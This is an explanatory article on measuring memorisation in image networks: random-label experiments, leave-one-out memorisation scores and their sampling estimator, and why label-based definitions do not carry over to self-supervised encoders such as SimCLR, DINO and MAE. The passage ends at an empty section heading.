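# Measuring memorisation in deep learning: label-based tests for classifiers and why they do not carry over to training without labels

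## What do memorisation and generalisation mean, and what changes when there are no labels?

A neural network generalises when it performs well on examples that were not in its training data. It memorises the label of a training example when it predicts that label correctly only because the labelled example was in the training data. Both definitions are easy to apply to a network that sorts pictures into named classes, but much harder to apply to the large image networks of the 2020s that train on unlabelled pictures, because these networks have no labels to predict or memorise.

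### Training with labels

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class, such as 0.7 for "bee" and 0.2 for "fly". Supervised training sets the parameters using pictures that people have already labelled. For each picture, the training program compares the output with the label and computes a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one picture is −log p, where p is the probability on the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 4.6 at p = 0.01. The program adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss on a small batch of pictures, then takes the next batch, and usually goes through the whole training set many times.

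To check how the network handles new pictures, researchers hold back a test set and compare the accuracy on it with the accuracy on the training set. The difference, called the train-test gap, is often large. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) reports that standard methods reach 95 to 100% training accuracy, even where test accuracy is much lower. The networks usually fit even pictures that are plainly mislabelled or show no recognisable feature of their class.

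Suppose a training set contains several hundred photographs labelled "bee". Nearly all show striped insects on flowers, but one looks like none of the others. It shows a dark blur with legs, taken from below through a dirty window. After training, the network outputs "bee" for the blur. Training on the other bees may have produced a pattern, perhaps something about the legs or the outline, that also fits the blur and will fit new bees. Or training may have tied this particular arrangement of pixels to the word "bee", and the network would have got the photograph wrong without training on it. The output and the loss are the same in both cases. To distinguish them, one would remove the photograph, train again and check whether the new network still outputs "bee". The memorisation score that Feldman and Zhang use is the resulting drop in the probability of a correct answer. If the blur has nothing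 in common with the other bees, the network can fit its label only by memorising it, and the same is true of any label that the rest of the data does not predict.

Memorisation concerns one training example, and generalisation concerns performance on new ones, so a single network can do both. Feldman and Zhang remark that machine-learning courses tend to teach them as opposites, which is misleading. A network can recognise ordinary bees by their stripes and fit a blurred picture by storing its label. If it has decent test accuracy but much higher training accuracy, it is almost certainly both generalising and memorising. For example, a network that scores 100% on its training set and 80% on its test set fails on a fifth of new pictures. The training pictures came from the same source, so for roughly a fifth of them the rest of the data should not have been enough to predict the label, yet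 the network gets them right. The gap between the two scores is therefore a fair estimate of total label memorisation, though it does not identify the memorised pictures. Whether memorising them also helps on new pictures has to be tested separately.

Most of the experiments on these questions use four public collections of images.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Training images | Test images |
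|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | Web photographs of varying size | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 |

The ImageNet figures are for the version that nearly everyone uses, and its 50,000 "validation" images usually serve as the test set. "Bee" is one of its classes. Both CIFAR datasets come from a pool of 80 million tiny images, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. They have the same number of training images, but CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, so an unusual picture in CIFAR-100 has fewer others that might resemble it. MNIST is relatively easy because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, so Feldman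 and Zhang included it mainly for comparison.

### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning trains on data without labels, such as the photograph of a bee without the word "bee", and makes its targets from the data itself. In early versions, the network solved small puzzles, such as working out where one piece of a picture sits relative to another or restoring the colours to a grey copy, as Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) recount in *DINOv3*. These puzzles serve only to train the encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called its representation, for use in later tasks. Chatbots that accept pictures commonly contain an encoder. In the systems that Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a visual encoder converts the image into vectors, and a language model works from those.

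Most current methods begin by making altered copies of each picture, called views. A view may be a crop, a version with shifted colours or added blur, or the picture with parts hidden. The methods fall into three families, which differ in what the network has to do with the views.

Contrastive learning asks it to match them up. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, each training step draws N pictures and makes two views of each, 2N in all. The encoder turns every view into a representation, 2,048 numbers long in their standard set-up, and a small extra network called the projection head turns that into a list of 128. For a given view i, the target is its partner j, the other view of the same picture. The loss is

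loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the projection head's outputs for the two views, the sum runs over every view k in the batch except i itself, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the closest matches count. This is cross-entropy again, with "which of these is the partner?" in place of "which class is this?". In the largest batches that Chen and colleagues tried, 8,192 pictures, a view of the odd bee has one partner and 16,382 wrong candidates. After training they throw the projection head away and keep the encoder.

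They also found that with only one kind of alteration, their network matched partners almost perfectly, yet a classifier built on its representations did badly. For cropping, they guess that two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so the network can pair them by colour alone. Distorting the colours as well prevents this. A low loss on the matching task may therefore mean only that the task was too easy, whereas in supervised training it at least means that the network classifies the training pictures correctly.

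Self-distillation does not use the wrong candidates. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO, which uses two networks of identical design, a student and a teacher. The student receives every view, including small crops, while the teacher receives only two large ones, typically covering more than half of the picture. Each network ends in a projection head that outputs probabilities over K categories, which do not correspond to human labels. The target is the teacher's output for one view, which the student must reproduce from a different view, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two outputs.

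Only the student learns from that loss. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's. After each step, they become λ times their old values plus (1 − λ) times the student's, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1 over training. The two networks' outputs could match perfectly if both networks gave the same output for every picture, a failure known as collapse. Caron and colleagues prevent this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's output and making its probabilities more peaked. Later tasks use the output of the network's main body and discard the projection head.

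Masked autoencoding (MAE) trains a network to fill in missing parts of a picture. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each picture into square patches, 196 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, and hide 75% of them at random. The encoder processes only the remaining 49. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output together with markers for the gaps and predicts the pixel values of the missing patches. The loss is the mean squared error between predicted and true pixels, on the hidden patches only. The share of hidden patches has to be high because neighbouring patches are so similar that a small gap is easy to fill by extending lines and textures. After training, He and colleagues discard the decoder and run the encoder on whole pictures.

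A class label is fixed before training begins and is the same for every classifier. Of the three self-supervised targets, only MAE's pixels are fixed in that way. SimCLR's task depends on which other pictures are in the batch, and DINO's target changes as the teacher changes. A loss of 0.5 under one method therefore has no equivalent under another. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (Wang, Kaleem and colleagues, 2024) also points out that none of these methods computes its loss directly on the representation that people go on to use. They compute it on the output of a projection head or a decoder. What training memorises about the odd bee could in principle be stored mostly in that head or decoder, which researchers delete after training.

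### Judging an encoder

Researchers test a representation on a downstream task, meaning a task the encoder is used for after its own training, because a representation is neither right nor wrong by itself. The most common test is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder, train a one-layer classifier on top of it with labels, and report the classifier's accuracy on a test set. On ImageNet in 2020, Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% this way, matching a supervised ResNet-50, a standard network design. Caron and colleagues reached 80.1% a year later. By 2025, a shortened training run of DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINO, reached 87.2%.

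Such figures depend on the test as well as on the encoder. Kaiming He and colleagues varied the depth of the MAE decoder, which is discarded after pretraining. With one block instead of eight, linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.5%. The same change made almost no difference after fine-tuning, which continues training the encoder itself with labels; accuracy was 84.8% with one block and 84.9% with eight. Their explanation is that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstructing pixels. In a deep decoder, the decoder's own layers do this, which leaves the encoder's output more useful for recognition. Fine-tuning can adapt a specialised encoder to recognition afterwards. The linear probe is also a supervised classifier with its own training set and its own generalisation gap, which complicates using it to measure what the encoder has memorised.

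Encoders are also used for downstream tasks other than classification, such as segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and estimating how far away things are. In the *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge (2026)*, a contest entry on outdoor scenes, a DINOv3 encoder with 840 million parameters scored 74.68%, against 66.05% for a supervised one with 3 billion. The two differ in architecture as well as in training, so labels alone may not explain the gap, but the result does show that an encoder can be used for a task very different from the one it was trained on. Generalisation for a classifier means doing the same task on new pictures, but for an encoder one must also specify the task, because a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. The existing definitions of memorisation cannot be applied at all to encoders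 trained without labels because, as Wang and colleagues observe, those definitions need a class label.

DINOv3 also shows how large models and datasets now are. Its largest version has 6.7 billion parameters. For its training data, Siméoni and colleagues selected 1,689 million images for variety from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts, then added images retrieved for their similarity to existing datasets, and several public datasets, including ImageNet. The training loss combines DINO's with a term based on masked modelling, in which the student must match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, describe self-distillation as the currently dominant approach and use DINOv3 as the baseline for their own encoder. The simpler approach of predicting pixels is still competitive, however.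 *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) presents Pixio, an updated MAE trained on 2 billion web images, with results comparable to or better than DINOv3's.

DINOv3's training set is so large that the network processed most of the images only a few times, and one might expect each of these to leave little trace. The main phase of training ran for a million steps of 4,096 images each, which gives roughly two passes, at most, over the average image outside ImageNet. But Siméoni and colleagues reserved a tenth of the steps for ImageNet alone, so the network processed each of its 1.28 million photographs about 320 times.

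## What does it show when a network fits random labels?

The random-label test shows how much a network could memorise, whereas the gap between training and test accuracy gives a rough total of label memorisation in ordinary training. Researchers assign the training labels at random, so the images carry no information about the labels and the network can fit them only by memorising them.

### The test and its variants

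Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They kept every training image but replaced its label with a class drawn at random. The new labels stayed fixed, since a network cannot memorise a label that changes on every pass. They trained with the usual optimiser and settings, and measured accuracy on the training set (against the random labels) and on the test set (against the true ones). On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a network that could only learn patterns would score about 10% on both sets, no better than guessing.

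A small version of Inception, a standard image network, scored 100% on the training set and 9.78% on the test set when trained on random labels. The table gives some of the results. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer.

| Data and network | Labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | True | Cropping, weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
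| CIFAR-10, small Inception | True | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, small Inception | Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |
| CIFAR-10, MLP with three hidden layers | True | None | 100% | 52.39% |
| CIFAR-10, MLP with three hidden layers | Random | None | 100% | 10.48% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | True | Augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | True | None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
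| ImageNet, Inception V3 | Random | None | 95.20% | 0.11% |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | Random | Dropout, weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to stall or slow down badly. The loss took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly. On ImageNet, the network fitted 95% of more than a million random labels without retuning.

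They also tried partial noise, giving each CIFAR-10 training image a random label with probability p. The network fitted the training set perfectly at every value of p, while test error rose steadily with p towards the 90% expected from random guessing. At intermediate values of p, then, the network was learning whatever pattern the labels still contained and memorising the rest.

In other versions, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each picture in a different order, or replaced the pictures with random noise, and the networks still fitted the labels. They began to fit random pixels sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because two photographs of cats look alike, which makes it hard to give them different labels, whereas two patches of noise are very different from each other.

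Regularisation techniques discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay keeps the parameters small, dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and augmentation trains on altered copies of the images. None of them reliably stopped networks from memorising random labels. The small Inception still fitted 100% of the random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay, and 99.93% with random cropping after longer training. Another network, AlexNet, did fail to converge on random labels with weight decay. When ImageNet networks were trained on true labels, removing all regularisation lowered test accuracy by 18 points to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularisation therefore helps, but it can't be the main reason that these networks generalise.

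### The trouble for theories based on capacity

Classical statistical learning theory explains generalisation by limiting what a model is able to fit. A network's model class is the set of all functions it could compute under some setting of its parameters, and the capacity of this class is roughly how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the central theorem that if and only if the capacity is finite, a large enough training set will, with high probability, bring training error close to true error for every function in the class at once. The training error of whichever function training picks is then a fair guide to its performance on new data. This guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller.

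Rademacher complexity is a common measure of capacity, and it is very nearly the random-label test in mathematical form. For a problem with two classes, written +1 and −1, and training inputs x₁ to xₙ, it is

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where H is the model class, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin, and E is the average over all the tosses. In words, it is how well the best function in the class can match coin-toss labels, on average. If the best function typically matches 60% of the tosses and misses 40%, the complexity is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A class with a single function scores 0, because it has no way to adapt to the tosses, and a class that can match any tosses scores 1. (*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) turns the idea into a tool, by adding outputs that predict random labels to a network.)

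Under the standard bound, test error exceeds training error by at most R(H) plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Zhang and colleagues expect R(H) to be close to 1 for two-class versions of the same problems, because their networks fit random labels perfectly. The bound then allows a gap of 100 percentage points, which no classifier can exceed.

Other measures have the same difficulty. The small Inception had a train-test gap of about 14 points with true labels and about 90 with random ones, using the same architecture, images and optimiser. Any bound that depends only on those three things must be at least 90 points, so it cannot explain why the gap with true labels is only 14. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's result can change when one example is replaced, because it also ignores the labels.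 Parameter counts don't explain how well a network generalises either. The MLP in the table has about 1.74 million parameters and the small Inception 1.65 million, and both fit random labels completely, yet with true labels and no regularisation their test accuracies are 33 points apart.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct examples of d numbers each. Their construction reduces each image to a weighted sum of its pixels, which uses d weights. It then sorts the images by this sum and gives each one a hidden unit whose threshold lies just below the image's sum, so that the unit outputs zero for every earlier image. Going up the list, each image switches on one new unit, whose output weight can be set to produce the assigned label without affecting any earlier image. The thresholds and output weights account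 for the other 2n. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the total is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments showed that ordinary training can find weights that fit random labels.

How much of learning theory this overturns is disputed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the narrow reading: the result does not mean that deep networks cannot generalise, only that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that nothing needed rethinking in the first place. Rademacher complexity fails here, Wilson agrees, but other frameworks that are decades old do not. One of them gives each function h a weight P(h), fixed before anyone looks at the data, with the weights adding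 up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[ (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ]

Functions with short descriptions can get large weights, so the bound is tight for a network that compresses into a small file, no matter how many other functions the architecture could have computed.

A rough calculation shows how this bound can distinguish a network trained on random labels from one trained on true labels. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces them needs a description at least that long. The square root then comes to about 1.07, so the bound does not limit the gap, which is correct for a network that performs at chance. If a network trained on the true labels could be compressed to 10,000 bits, the same formula would limit its gap to about 26 points. Wilson also reports that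 a Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than deep learning, reproduces Zhang and colleagues' results with noisy CIFAR-10 labels, fitting the wrong labels perfectly and still generalising reasonably well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are wary of explanations of this kind. The classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a whole model class, whereas the newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that training finds. The group argues that no theorem connects generalisation to the simplicity of an individual function, and that using the word "simplicity" makes this gap easy to miss. Wilson's inequality is a theorem about individual functions, so its guarantee seems to stand despite this objection. But it does not fully explain generalisation, because it does not show why training on true labels should find a compressible function when the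 same network can represent so many others.

### Patterns first, then noise

The order in which networks learn things may be part of the answer. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained an MLP for a single pass through the data, 100 times from different random starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When random noise replaced the images, misclassification rates varied between examples no more than expected by chance. If the network simply stored examples one by one, some should not be consistently easier than others, so the easy ones are probably those that fit a pattern the network learns early.

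Arpit and colleagues then randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on held-out images during training. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the noise. Over the same period the fitted function became more complicated. They measured this by the share of images whose predicted class flips after a change too small for a person to notice, which rose sharply as the network fitted the noise. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a related difference in the weights. With true labels the inner layers end up low-rank, meaning that they use few independent directions, while with random labels their rank is much higher.

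Arpit and colleagues also qualify what Zhang and colleagues found about regularisation. They found that dropout in particular could limit how well a network fits random labels while barely affecting its accuracy on real data. The two results are compatible, because a technique can slow memorisation considerably and still not prevent it if training continues long enough.

The noise only partly overwrites the patterns, despite the fall in held-out accuracy. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on partly random labels until the networks had fitted most or all of them, then examined the inner layers. For each class, they collected a layer's outputs on all the training images carrying that label, right or wrong, and found the main directions in which those outputs vary. They assigned each new image to the class whose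 directions lay closest to the layer's output for that image. This simple classifier, or probe, uses the same corrupted labels as the network did.

At the heaviest level of partial noise, they redrew each label at random with probability 0.8, which changed about 72% of the labels. An MLP trained this way on MNIST scored 34% on the test set, while the probe on its later layers scored over 80%. A convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image) trained the same way on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, scored 25%, while the probe scored about 75%. Across eight combinations of network and dataset and four levels of noise, the probe on the best layer was more accurate than the network's own output in every case except a ResNet-18 with 20% noise.

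After the redrawing, about 28% of the images labelled "7" are sevens, and each of the other nine digits makes up about 8%. A method that pools all the images with a given label can still identify the most common digit. The probe could therefore be succeeding because pooling is robust to label noise, regardless of what training did to the inner layers. To check this, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in the follow-up paper *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, applied the probe to networks with random, untrained weights. At low noise, the probe always did better on the trained networks. At the heaviest noise there were exceptions, including the MNIST network, where the probe did better before training than after. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence that training put anything useful in the inner layers, though the Fashion-MNIST result does not have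 this problem.

The follow-up has stronger evidence from the course of training. In most of the networks, the probe's accuracy and the network's own accuracy rose together early on, but after the peak the network's accuracy fell further than the probe's. Ketha and Ramaswamy then built a simpler probe with one direction per class and replaced the network's final layer of weights with those directions. In many cases test accuracy jumped without further training. Accuracy on the corrupted training labels dropped to roughly the share that were still correct, so the network no longer reproduced the wrong labels. This fits an inference in the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) that memorisation happens mostly in the last few layers. Replacing the weights did not work on the ResNet-18, where probing the later layers gave no better accuracy than the network's own output.

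### What a network learns when every label is random

Fully random labels are unrelated to the images, but the images still share features that a network can learn. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks learn some of these. The first layer's weights align with the principal components of the image patches, which are the directions in which the patches vary most. The paper proves this for inputs with a Gaussian distribution and reports observing it on CIFAR-10. The proof uses a symmetry argument. The starting weights have no preferred direction and the labels are unrelated to the images, so only the statistics of the images can give the trained weights one.

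The alignment speeds up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 different images. It learned the second set faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Training also makes weights larger, which can speed up later learning by itself, so they scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage. In a small network, they also replaced the trained first-layer filters with random ones that had the same overall statistics. This gave nearly the same speed-up, so the benefit cannot have come from storing particular images.

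In the main example, pretraining on random labels sped up later training but left the network with lower test accuracy on real labels than one trained from scratch. With a different initialisation scale and number of random classes, pretraining slowed later training, apparently because many units in the later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding to new images. Making the network wider reduced this problem.

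Any fit to random labels is memorisation, but the weights that produce it contain more than memorised labels. Maennel and colleagues left altered copies of the images out of their experiments because the copies would add a training signal of their own. They point out that Exemplar-CNN, an early method of learning without labels, amounts to training on random labels with a separate class for every image, plus a great many altered copies.

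### Do networks memorise in the same way?

Networks that memorise the same random labels might also treat a new image alike, for example if each gave it the label of the most similar training image and they all judged similarity the same way. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this with groups of 20 convolutional networks that differed within each group only in their random starting weights. One group trained on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, one with random labels and one with random pixels in place of the images. Attri and Guth measured disagreement by comparing the networks' predicted probabilities on each image. The measure is zero if all 20 give the same probabilities, and large if they are confident of different classes.

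With true labels, disagreement between networks stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but grew more confident and disagreed more on test images as training went on. The gap between training and test disagreement was even larger with random pixels, where test disagreement was close to what independent random choices would give. For real images with random labels, it stayed somewhat below that level, so the networks may have a little in common, perhaps from the image statistics that Maennel and colleagues identified. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had already concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

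Attri and Guth also measured how many times a network must process each example before it has memorised the set. They trained on subsets of 3,125 to 50,000 images and recorded the first pass at which training accuracy reached 95%. If a network stored each label separately, the number of passes should not depend on how many unrelated examples there are, and if the examples competed for space it should rise. In fact it fell. With batch size and learning rate held fixed, the results fitted

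t₉₅ = a + b/n

where t₉₅ is the number of presentations per example and n the number of examples. The fitted a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The fitted b was nearly the same for all three, between 72,000 and 78,000.

For random labels with b = 75,000, the formula gives about 36 presentations per image for the full 50,000 images (b/n = 1.5) and about 59 for 3,125 images (b/n = 24). The larger set has 16 times as many labels to memorise but needs only about ten times as many presentations in total.

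Multiplying the formula by n gives a total of an + b presentations. One possible reading is that training needs about 75,000 presentations to get started, whatever the task, and then about 35 more for each randomly labelled image. Attri and Guth do not settle on a mechanism. They also caution that they ran each setting only once and that the formula summarises their measurements and is not a general law. When they increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset, the number of passes needed still fell for random labels, but with random pixels the networks failed to memorise the larger sets within 100 passes.

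This result seems to conflict with an earlier one from Arpit and colleagues, who found that larger datasets took more passes to fit, and that the increase was much steeper when noise replaced the images. Neither experiment settles why the results differ. Part of the explanation could be that Arpit and colleagues used a two-layer MLP and trained it to 100% accuracy instead of 95%. Capacity could also contribute. Attri and Guth found that a network has to be wider to memorise a larger set of random labels, so adding examples might slow fitting in a network close to its limit and speed it up in one with capacity to spare.

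### From what a network can memorise to what it does memorise

All of these experiments force a network to memorise by giving it nothing else to learn. Fitting 50,000 random labels shows how much the small Inception can store, but the same network may store far less when it trains on true labels, because it can learn patterns instead. Arpit and colleagues' results suggest that it does behave differently on real data. Partly random labels are closer to ordinary training, and the researcher knows which labels are wrong and must have been memorised. But the blurred photograph of a bee has a correct label, and shuffling labels cannot show whether the network worked that label out from the other bees or stored it, so one has to train the network without the photograph to find out.

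## How is the memorisation of a single example measured by leaving it out?

Measuring the memorisation score of the blurred bee photograph requires training many networks with it and many without it. Doing this separately for every picture in a large dataset would take millions of training runs, but a sampling method reduces the number to a few thousand.

### The definition

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the score for a training procedure A, a training set S and the i-th example in S, which is a picture xᵢ with the label yᵢ:

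mem(A, S, i) = Pr[ h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S ] − Pr[ h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S without example i ]

The procedure A includes everything that turns a dataset into a network, such as the architecture, the optimiser, the augmentation and the number of passes over the data. Each h is one network that A produces, and h(xᵢ) is the class it predicts for the picture xᵢ.

Both probabilities are taken over repeated trainings because the starting weights, the order of the batches and the crops all vary. Two runs of A on the same data therefore produce different networks, and one may classify the blur as a bee while the other classifies it as a fly. If a researcher trained only one network with the photograph and one without, the two might classify it differently by chance. These probabilities are also different from the ones a network outputs. A network that gives "bee" 0.4 and every other class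 less counts as correct, just like one that gives "bee" 0.99.

Suppose 99% of the networks trained with the blurred picture predict its label, and 20% of those trained without it do. Its score is 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79. An ordinary picture of a bee might have rates of 100% and 98%, for a score of 0.02. A picture of a fly mislabelled "bee" might have rates of 98% and 1%, for a score of 0.97. A picture that networks fail to fit even when they train on it also scores about 0, so a low score does not always mean that a picture is easy. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score is above a fixed constant, such as 0.5.

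Feldman also showed that the average score over a training set equals the train-test gap in expectation. The first term averages to the training accuracy, and the second to the accuracy on new pictures, because the networks in the second term never trained on example i. An average of 0.2 could come from a fifth of the pictures scoring 1 or from every picture scoring 0.2, so telling these cases apart requires the individual scores.

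### The cost of doing it directly

Estimating the first probability takes only one batch of networks trained on all of S, because the same batch can be used for every example. The second probability needs a separate batch for each example, trained on S without that example. The share of correct answers among r networks has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√r), so an error of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trainings per example, or n/σ² for n examples. With 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, that is 100 trainings per example and five million in total. Guaranteeing σ = 0.1 requires at least 25 trainings per example, which would still come to 1.25 million.

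In 2020, Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 160 passes. Each pass took about a minute and a half on one graphics processor, so each training run took about four hours. Five million runs would take that processor some 2,300 years. Processors have become faster since then, but Li, Luo and colleagues still call retraining for each removed example prohibitive on modern datasets in their 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*.

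### One set of networks for every example

Feldman and Zhang avoid most of this cost by leaving out many examples at once:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each containing m of the n examples.
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. For each example, divide the t networks into those whose subset included it and those whose subset did not.
4. Subtract the second group's share of correct answers from the first group's.

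This method needs fewer networks because each one is used for every example. With m = 0.7n, each network trains on 35,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 pictures and not on the other 15,000, so it supplies one result for every picture's score.

An invented case with ten networks shows the arithmetic:

| Example | Trained with it | Correct | Trained without it | Correct | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
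| Blurred bee | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
| Ordinary bee | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Fly labelled "bee" | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The group sizes differ because the subsets are random, but the same ten networks supply all three rows.

This procedure estimates the example's average score over random training sets of size m, which differs slightly from the original definition, which uses the full set. A larger m brings the two closer together but leaves fewer networks trained without any given example. Feldman and Zhang chose m = 0.7n as a compromise, with t = 4,000 for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and t = 2,000 for ImageNet.

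The same networks also yield the influence of one example on another. For training example i and test example j, a picture x′ⱼ with the label y′ⱼ, this is

infl(A, S, i, j) = Pr[ h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ | h trained on S ] − Pr[ h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ | h trained on S without example i ]

The memorisation score is therefore an example's influence on itself. Researchers can also measure influence on other examples to look for test pictures that networks get right because of one particular training picture.

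### How many networks are enough

Feldman and Zhang proved a bound on the estimator's error. If p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n, then for every example

average squared error ≤ 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

The first two terms come from the two groups of networks, and the smaller group contributes more. The last term accounts for the chance that a group has very few networks or none, and it becomes negligible once t is in the thousands. With m = 0.7n, p is 0.3, so for t = 2,000 the bound is 1/600 + 1/1,400 ≈ 0.0024. Its square root, the typical error, is about 0.05.

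| Networks trained (t) | Typical error, upper bound | Typical error for a coin-toss example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4,000 | 0.035 | 0.014 |

The right-hand column gives the error calculated directly for an example that networks always get right after training on it and get right half the time when trained without it. This error is smaller than the bound partly because the proof uses separate networks for the two terms, while Feldman and Zhang use every network for both. The error is even smaller for examples that networks trained without them nearly always get right or nearly always get wrong.

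Ten networks are too few for a useful estimate by either column. Only about three of them will have trained without the blurred bee. If the networks that trained on it always classify it correctly, the estimate can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and one lucky guess changes it by a third. With 4,000 networks, about 1,200 will have trained without it.

Training a few thousand networks still takes a lot of computing time. At four hours each, the 4,000 CIFAR-100 networks took about 16,000 hours on one processor. The 2,000 ImageNet networks took about 50 hours each on eight processors, or roughly 800,000 processor-hours in total. This is why Feldman and Zhang did not use the most accurate training methods of the time, and why they published the scores for others to use. Researchers still use them. For example, *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) takes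 its CIFAR-100 memorisation scores directly from the 2020 release, noting that new ones would require thousands of trainings.

### Pictures with low, middling and high scores

Feldman and Zhang show pictures with memorisation scores near 0, 0.5 and 1, including some from the "bee" class of CIFAR-100. Some of the pictures near 0 are clearly typical of their class, while those near 1 are atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. At a score of 0.5, about half of the networks trained without the picture still classify it correctly, assuming that networks trained on it fit it. Whether a particular network does so depends on its random initialisation and the other examples in its training subset.

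High scores are common except in MNIST, the easiest of the datasets. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures (about 36%) score above 0.25, and in ImageNet about 32% score 0.3 or more. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) used the same estimator on networks of different sizes and found that most pictures score close to 0 or close to 1.

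The 0.25 cut-off is a convention. Feldman and Zhang chose it as "a significant level of memorization", and it is half the value of 0.5 in Feldman's own example. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025), which studies networks that learn several tasks in sequence, calls the cut-off "rather arbitrary". It repeats its main comparison with cut-offs of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and finds the same general trends. It also finds that the average score and the share of pictures above 0.25 both rise with the number of classes.

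### Agreement between runs and between architectures

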